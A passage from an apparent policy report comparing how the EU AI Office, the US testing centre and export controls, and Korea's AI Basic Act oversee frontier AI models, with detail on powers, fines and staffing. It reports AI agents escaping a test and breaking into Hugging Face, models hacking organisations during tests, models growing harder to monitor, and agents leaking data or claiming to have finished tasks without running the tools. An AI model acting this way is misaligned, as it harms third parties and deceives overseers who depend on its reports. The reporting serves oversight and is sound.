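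An API alone may give testers only the public version of a model, with its safeguards in place. "Other technical means" seems broad enough to cover a version with the safeguards removed, but nobody has tested that reading because the European Commission has not publicly used the article. The Commission set out the procedure for evaluations and fines in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

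The condition on orders to reduce systemic risks makes the office's legal power depend on its capacity to test. The office, or experts working for it, must first run an evaluation that would withstand a challenge. Press reports of a dangerous model are not enough, nor is a worrying safety report from the company itself. Article 93 attaches no such condition to a restriction or recall, but a company would surely challenge one in court, and the Commission would then want test results.

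Withdrawing a model that people use over the internet would mean switching it off for customers in the EU. Withdrawal would have much less effect on a model that anybody can download, because the copies already on people's computers would stay there.

### Fines and dates

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Act and the European Commission's *Article 101* web page.

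A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €300 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to all providers with a turnover below €500 million, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must hear the company before deciding.

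Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act's fines of up to 7% of turnover apply to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, not to breaches of model providers' duties. For comparison, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A model provider would need a turnover of almost €30 billion before the AI Act allowed a fine that large.

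Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the safety rules. In theory, a company that expected a damning evaluation might do better to refuse it and pay the fine. But the EU can also take a model off its market, which makes refusal a bad choice for any company that earns much of its money in Europe.

Providers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111, providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released later, including every frontier model of 2026, had to comply from their first day on the market. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not these duties or the Commission's powers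 to enforce them.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on what counts as a "state-of-the-art" evaluation. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in the summer of 2025, gives much more. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and includes CBRN among the risks to assess.

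Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Article 55 of the Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code, so it binds Meta as much as OpenAI. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, and the office can check whether it has done what it promised. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But a signatory can still break the Act, and only following an official European standard gives a company the stronger protection of a legal presumption that it complies.

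The distinction between the Code and the Act affects how firmly the Commission can insist on external testing. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the AI Act requires companies with very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not mention external experts, and the Act's explanatory recitals allow for internal or independent testing "as appropriate". The detailed expectation of external testing comes from the Code. A signatory could hardly object to Virkkunen's version, but a non-signatory such as Meta could argue that its own staff are enough, and the Commission would have to explain why they are not.

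In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. No rule compels them to disclose these as decisions, and access to the model would not reveal them. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

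Two companies could both follow the Code and still produce reports that nobody can compare. Article 91 partly remedies this by letting the AI Office ask a company why it stopped testing when it did. But the office would have to ask each company separately, and the public would not normally see the answers.

### What the office has done with its powers

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he was well placed to know because his law firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that can't be right for all the requests, because Borak (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information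 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The requests came in two sets. One set covered model security, independent external testing, and how companies monitor models on the market. Virkkunen confirmed that it had gone to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance.

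Companies were probably obliged to answer, even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's enforcement rules for certain AI systems that the office supervises, a company may decline a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Virkkunen had also told the Parliament in June that requests would become mandatory in August. No company seems to have tested whether it could refuse, since those that received the safety questions replied.

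The requests followed security incidents involving both companies' models. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. By September, a Commission spokesman was saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about the questions to the two companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted her view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

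The Commission sent its second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Explaining the new questions to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The duty to report therefore depends on how well companies monitor their systems, because even the threat of a fine can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. This is perhaps the best argument for the office to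 test models itself.

The Act also may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, a legal difficulty that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to an unreleased model in a laboratory, even if the model does damage elsewhere.

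The opposing argument is that the Act does apply, because the evaluations in Article 55 make most sense before release and Article 2's exclusion for pre-release testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escaped a closed environment does not fit neatly into either closed or real-world testing. The exclusion also does little to help a company if the model was already on sale. The Commission has so far acted as if the Act applies, and the companies have answered its questions, so no court has had to decide.

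Asked in November what might come next, Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations were possible. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wanted the Commission to move faster. Their open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk, called for the full sequence of evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission's caution is easier to defend for fines than for evaluations, because a fine requires a proven breach, while the office can evaluate a model on the grounds that it does not yet know enough about it.

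### Are there enough people to use the powers?

Before August, critics had predicted that the office would have too few staff. Stan's (2026) headline was *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) cited an AI researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people, about four times as many as the unit had. It attributed the slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with private AI salaries.

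The Commission's own target is better evidence than the figure of 150, which is one person's estimate. In June 2025 Virkkunen wrote that the Commission aimed to have 202 full-time posts by the end of the year. In June 2026 she reported a little over 140 staff. If both figures cover the same posts, the office had filled about 70% of them half a year after the deadline.

The Commission has mostly replied by pointing to the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff and the support they get from ENISA and the Scientific Panel. It has attracted some people with the right experience, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. In September it also said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what companies told it, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments.

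These are reasonable answers to the charge that the office cannot read a safety report critically, but they are less convincing on testing. UK AISI has published results on named frontier models, while in September the AI Office was still building the place where it would test them. The office may have done more in private, as UK AISI certainly has, but a company deciding whether to cooperate has no published evaluation from the office to worry about.

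The unit has only about 40 people, so it has to choose its targets carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an appeal for early use of the powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe warned in Dagens PS against devoting all the office's effort to cyber-attacks and loss of control because those risks make headlines. Both could be right, but the unit is too small to do much about both concerns.

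Possible American retaliation is a further reason for the office to hesitate. After the Google fine, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, saw a risk that the American government would treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests. Most of the companies concerned are American, so almost any serious use of Article 93 would carry that risk. A Commission official told Soares that the office's approach was "constructive dialogue" with providers.

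The office may try to make up for its small size by using outside testers. On 27 November it asked for expert proposals on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get long-term access, much like an employee's, to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. They could see models that the company uses only internally and logs of its agents' activity, neither of which an API would expose. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

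In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office left the difficult details open. It asked who should count as qualified, whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, how long a company could delay publishing the findings, and on what grounds it could redact parts of them. The workshop to discuss the answers will take place online in January 2027.

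## United States: a small testing centre and federal power held elsewhere

The American equivalent of UK AISI is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of about $10 million a year. It tests models by agreement with companies and can't order them to do anything. In June 2026, the same department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers worldwide. The federal government has considerable power over frontier models, but other offices hold that power, and its legal basis is uncertain.

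### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The US centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is the title of its official NIST web page and the name used in an Associated Press report of 30 November 2026, carried by WSOC-TV.

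That page gives no date for the change, but the cause is clearly Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence*, cites the order as the reason for its new wording. Agencies need not alter old documents, so the centre's reports from July 2026 still carry the name CAISI.

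The centre's purpose changed along with its name in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". The centre became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of "adversaries", including whether they contain hidden backdoors. Abroad, it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". American officials might well apply that phrase to the rules that the EU's AI Office enforces, which could make cooperation between the two bodies awkward.

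The 2026 renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary. The earlier mandate, which Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* still displays, opens with the same sentence as today's, except that it has "AI" where NIST now writes "SI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Researchers normally reserve the term for systems that outperform people at nearly everything, but the centre's remit has not narrowed to those systems. The remit could still change, because Trump's science adviser must now propose a new legal definition.

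### Voluntary access, with the NSA in charge

US CAISI does no better than UK AISI on the four questions about binding force. No statute or executive order now in force appears to establish it. In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI risks, which had given federal policy a safety focus. Developers work with the centre under what NIST calls "voluntary agreements", and the centre can't delay a release or impose a penalty.

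The White House briefly considered a stricter policy in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its reported ability to find software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe".

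The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder than an earlier draft. It asks for up to 30 days of access before release, while the draft had asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber-attacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government this access before any other trusted partner receives the model, and help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

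US CAISI has no named role in any of this. The director of NIST is only one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. The threshold depends only on cyber skills. A model that could help a bioterrorist but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model, so federal testers would see it only under another agreement, such as those the centre has signed.

Officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). It was still not public on 9 September, when a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to release it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the rules on how long testers keep a model and who else receives it should be secret too.

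### Agreements and published tests

In May 2026 US CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements provide for evaluations before release and research into the capabilities and security of frontier models, according to a NIST announcement quoted by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The newspaper attributed the administration's new interest in testing largely to Mythos. It also reported that David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", had left in March, and that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had since taken a leading role in AI policy.

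These agreements cover most of the leading American developers, though CSIS does not list one with Meta. The centre also has an advantage over UK AISI because the US government wants American testers to see new models first, as the September dispute showed.

The centre's recent published evaluations reveal little about that access, because they mostly cover Chinese models that anybody can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. An earlier evaluation, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the DeepSeek models well behind. These evaluations fit the centre's mandate to assess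 adversaries' systems.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what the centre can do with a model it is free to test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in cyber. UK AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, which is close enough to make both estimates more believable.

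The centre compares models on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 100 points stronger has a chance of about 64%, and one 400 points stronger has a chance of about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). Each percentage point gained is worth more near the top. Going from 50% to 90% is worth about 382 points, while going from 90% to 99% is worth about 417, because it cuts failures from one in ten to one in a hundred.

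GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. NIST released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. That was too late to influence the release, but the assessment is still useful to a government department deciding whether to ban the model from its offices.

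The centre has one way to influence developers without power over them. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a federal platform called USAi. Companies that want federal customers therefore have a commercial reason to do well in the tests.

### Ten million dollars and borrowed expertise

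The Associated Press put the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's. That implies about $80 million a year for the British institute, a figure the UK government's announcements don't provide. The American institute's one-year funding in 2024 was also $10 million. Either the budget hasn't grown since then, even though there are more companies to test, or the AP repeated an old figure.

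NIST's page on the centre gives no headcount. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The technical team is therefore almost certainly much smaller than UK AISI's.

The budget understates what the government can test, because the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies help the centre develop methods and run evaluations. This gives it access to knowledge about weapons that a standards agency would not otherwise have. NIST's mandate for the centre covers only unclassified evaluations, and the June order gives the classified cyber work to the NSA-led group. The most sensitive American tests may therefore never appear under US CAISI's name.

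NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In May 2026 it dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and announced six working groups, including one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments since 2024, so the consortium is hard to count as testing capacity.

### The letter that switched off two models

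The government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 with an "is-informed letter". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send such a letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 12 June, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

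On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that a letter of 30 June ended the rule for both models after 18 days. It traced the original concern, that users could jailbreak the models, to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for a rule that applied equally to civilian users in Canada.

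Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet probably isn't an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

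The government's likely reply is that access to a model can transfer the technology behind it. A foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from the version that a computer runs. The regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export either. This argument is persuasive about what the current rules allow but less so about what they should allow, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities in this way.

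Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the restriction a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, US CAISI, was responsible for that. This is the closest link on record between US testing and the use of federal power to compel companies, but Kessler did not say what the centre had tested or found.

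He also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. That makes the order's 30 days of access less voluntary than it looks, because a developer may lawfully refuse but then risks receiving a letter. Under the 2018 Act, wilful violations of the export rules carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

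This power lets BIS keep foreigners from using a model, however, not enter a laboratory and test it. BIS could perhaps make testing a condition of a licence, but a company that sold only to Americans would not need one. The June letter also affected American users, but only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. A company that could do so could obey a similar letter and keep selling the model to Americans, however dangerous it was.

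Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic had a narrower objection. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The European Commission, which has roughly that kind of process, had not restricted any model by early December, whereas Lutnick acted within days of a release and reversed his decision before the end of the month.

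### The accord and the states

On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Trump and six companies signed a separate accord on AI safety (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

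The auditors and the companies' own boards therefore do the checking. Trump said he would also name someone to oversee the accord, but that person cannot penalise companies for breaking it. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but a company that did so can still release a dangerous model if the procedures are poor. Microsoft did not sign the accord, although it has a testing agreement with US CAISI.

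California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework, but they don't rely on US CAISI to check the results. State legislatures can't assign work to a federal agency, and because CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, it could not guarantee a state that it would get to test any particular model. The administration is also hostile to state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge them in court. States can still impose duties on companies, and disclosure has been the easiest duty to pass. CSIS recounts that lawmakers in California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills. Developers there need only disclose whether they used outside evaluation, while Illinois requires it.

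## Korea: an institute named in law and a ministry that enforces

Unlike Britain and the United States, Korea has written its AI safety institute into a statute, the AI Basic Act. The act also lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate AI companies and order them to correct breaches, but the institute itself can't issue orders. A company that ignores the ministry can be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,300.

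### A small team inside a state research institute

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state body under the science ministry. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's task as evaluating the risks of AI models and researching ways to prevent or reduce them. The institute also aims to help Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad, which is in slight tension with testing their products.

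The institute's director is Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security whose term runs until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). He was still director in 2026, when ZDNet Korea interviewed him for *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). At the institute's opening, he told companies "We are not a regulatory agency", much as British ministers said of UK AISI.

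The institute has three sections besides research support, according to Korea AISI's *Organization*. One handles policy, foreign partners and AI risks to national security. Another classifies risks, runs evaluations and builds the systems for running them. The third does more basic research.

The institute opened with eight staff, all on loan from ETRI. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a plan to have 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The institute's organisation page gives no headcount. Even if the institute has reached 30, its entire staff, including policy staff, would be less than a third the size of UK AISI's technical team.

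*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the institute's director expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026, which he planned to spend on testing capacity and partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI. The nearest public figure for the institute's budget covers the whole ministry. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that ministry data obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, show 27.4 billion won (about $20 million) for AI safety and trust in the proposed 2027 budget. That sum also has to pay for work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so the institute's share is probably well below $20 million.

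### The safety duties and the models they miss

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 gave a legal basis to the institute, which had opened a month before the vote. CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) describes the institute's legal purpose as protecting people's lives, physical well-being and property from AI risks and keeping public trust. Article 12 makes the institute harder to abolish than UK AISI, but gives it no right to demand a model from a developer.

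Much of the law's detail is in an enforcement decree and in the notices and guidelines below it. The ministry missed its own deadline of June 2025 for a draft decree and released one on 8 September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Companies then had about four and a half months before the law took effect.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's duties into three tracks. The first requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The second places wider duties on operators of "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The third, under Article 32, sets safety requirements for the most powerful models. Only this third track overlaps much with an AI safety institute's usual work.

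These safety requirements can apply to a model if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes this figure from the ministry's notice on the decree. The operator of such a model may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on this work.

The Korean threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same rule of thumb as before (six times parameters times tokens), a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it:

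6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26.

In January 2026 the government believed that no model, in Korea or abroad, met the Korean criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. On computing power alone, this is hard to believe. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The largest AI companies own clusters of that size, so some frontier models have probably passed the computing threshold.

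The most likely explanation is that training compute isn't the only test. The Korea Herald describes the criteria as technical thresholds that "include" it, so a model may have to meet others as well. Outsiders can't easily check whether a closed model meets the compute threshold, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. Only developers of qualifying models have to report to the ministry. The government does not appear to have named such a model since January, and no developer is publicly known to have reported under these rules.

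The EU's safety duties for the most powerful models had applied since August 2025, so Korea's frontier duties were a first only if the comparison is between individual countries. Korean officials called them a world first, and the newspaper contrasted them with the EU's law, which it described as focused on how people use AI.

The government also said in January that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact AI, although highly automated cars might later. The transparency rules, including the labelling of AI-generated content, were therefore the part of the law that most Korean companies would notice.

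### What 30 million won can do

The ministry can open a fact-finding investigation and then order a company to correct a breach or suspend the activity. It can fine a company that ignores the order. These breaches carry no criminal penalties.

A grace period of at least a year suspends investigations, corrective orders and fines for ordinary breaches, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry can still act in exceptional cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Normal enforcement can therefore start no earlier than 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the grace period. In the meantime, a help desk answers companies' questions about whether the law applies to them.

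The fine looks very small compared with the size of the companies that could face it. Foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google qualified.

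For a company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of that revenue, or about 16 minutes' worth. The EU's maximum of 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much. The Korean maximum is an even smaller share of revenue for OpenAI and Google, which are far larger.

A start-up with annual sales of 300 million won could lose a tenth of its sales to the same 30 million won fine. The penalty is therefore largest, relative to sales, for companies that could never afford to train a frontier model.

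A large company may still obey the ministry's orders because it doesn't want to be known for defying the government of a country where it has millions of users. Obeying an order to label content also costs little. But a company has a financial reason to disobey when obeying would cost more than the fine of 30 million won ($20,300), as delaying a major launch by a day surely would. The fine for ignoring a suspension order is the same. Even if the ministry could impose it a hundred times, the total would be 0.3% of the revenue of a company that takes in 1 trillion won.

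Because ETRI is under the ministry, the institute and the ministry could combine their work, and a worrying test result could in principle lead to an investigation. The grace period has given the ministry little chance to try this. A developer that granted the institute voluntary access would be giving evidence to the enforcer's research arm, but the possible fine is probably too small to deter companies from granting access.

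### Forty-two models and very few scores

The institute kept almost all its test results private until June 2026. In May it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026, or two to three a month. The list gave the models' names and what they were tested for, but no scores (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, ZDNet Korea). UK AISI had done roughly the opposite with 22 models, withholding their names.

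The 42 include open-source models, so the total doesn't show how many developers granted access. One of the few publicly described evaluations was of Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The institute ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, and they presented it as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

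The first report with detailed figures appeared on 15 June 2026. The institute and its Singaporean counterpart had tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions, with no attacker trying to trick them. Some agents looked up, passed on or disclosed information that they should have protected. Agents that were good at the task were not necessarily careful with data, and what an agent recognised often did not match what it did.

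Some agents also claimed to have finished a job without running the tools it required. Testers who relied on an agent's own account would count such a job as done, so they also need a record of what the agent did.

The report labels the models A, B and C, so a government office choosing between two agents could learn from it which risks to look for, but not which agent to buy. The director has since promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company refuses, and said some names might still be withheld. Companies can therefore still keep embarrassing results from the public.

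People in the industry gave another explanation for the secrecy in 이's ZDNet Korea article. They said published scores would expose the gap between leading foreign models and the Korean ones that the science ministry is backing through its "independent AI foundation model" project. If they are right, the institute has a conflict of interest, because the same ministry oversees it and wants those models to do well.

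The institute's access to foreign developers has improved, at least on paper. The ministry signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. The OpenAI agreement covers testing methods for high-risk fields and joint evaluations using the institute's Korean-language data. Under the Anthropic agreement, the two sides plan to red-team autonomous agents and test for misuse in Korean. ZDNet Korea's account of the three agreements mentions no promise of access to models before release, the kind of access UK AISI briefly lost in September.

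By October the institute was testing recent Korean and foreign models for cyber skills, national-security risks and autonomous behaviour, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, which describes a visit to its offices in Seongnam, near Seoul. The institute also takes part in the Network's joint tests. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical or biological weapons among its example risks. The institute counts as operational because it has a director, staff and a published test.

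### Testing in Korean

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean, and an English test would miss some harms that depend on local knowledge. The institute has its own Korean test data, but the better-documented Korean test sets come from companies and universities.

TTA, the university KAIST and Kakao built AssurAI as part of a science ministry programme. It has 9,560 test items in 35 risk categories. Kakao used it to compare two of its small Kanana-2 models with similar models from Google and Alibaba, and had another language model grade the answers. 정, in *카카오 경량 언어모델 '카나나-2', 글로벌 모델 안전성 앞섰다*, reported these overall scores, where higher is safer:

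| Size | Kakao's Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters (Kanana) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters (Kanana) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

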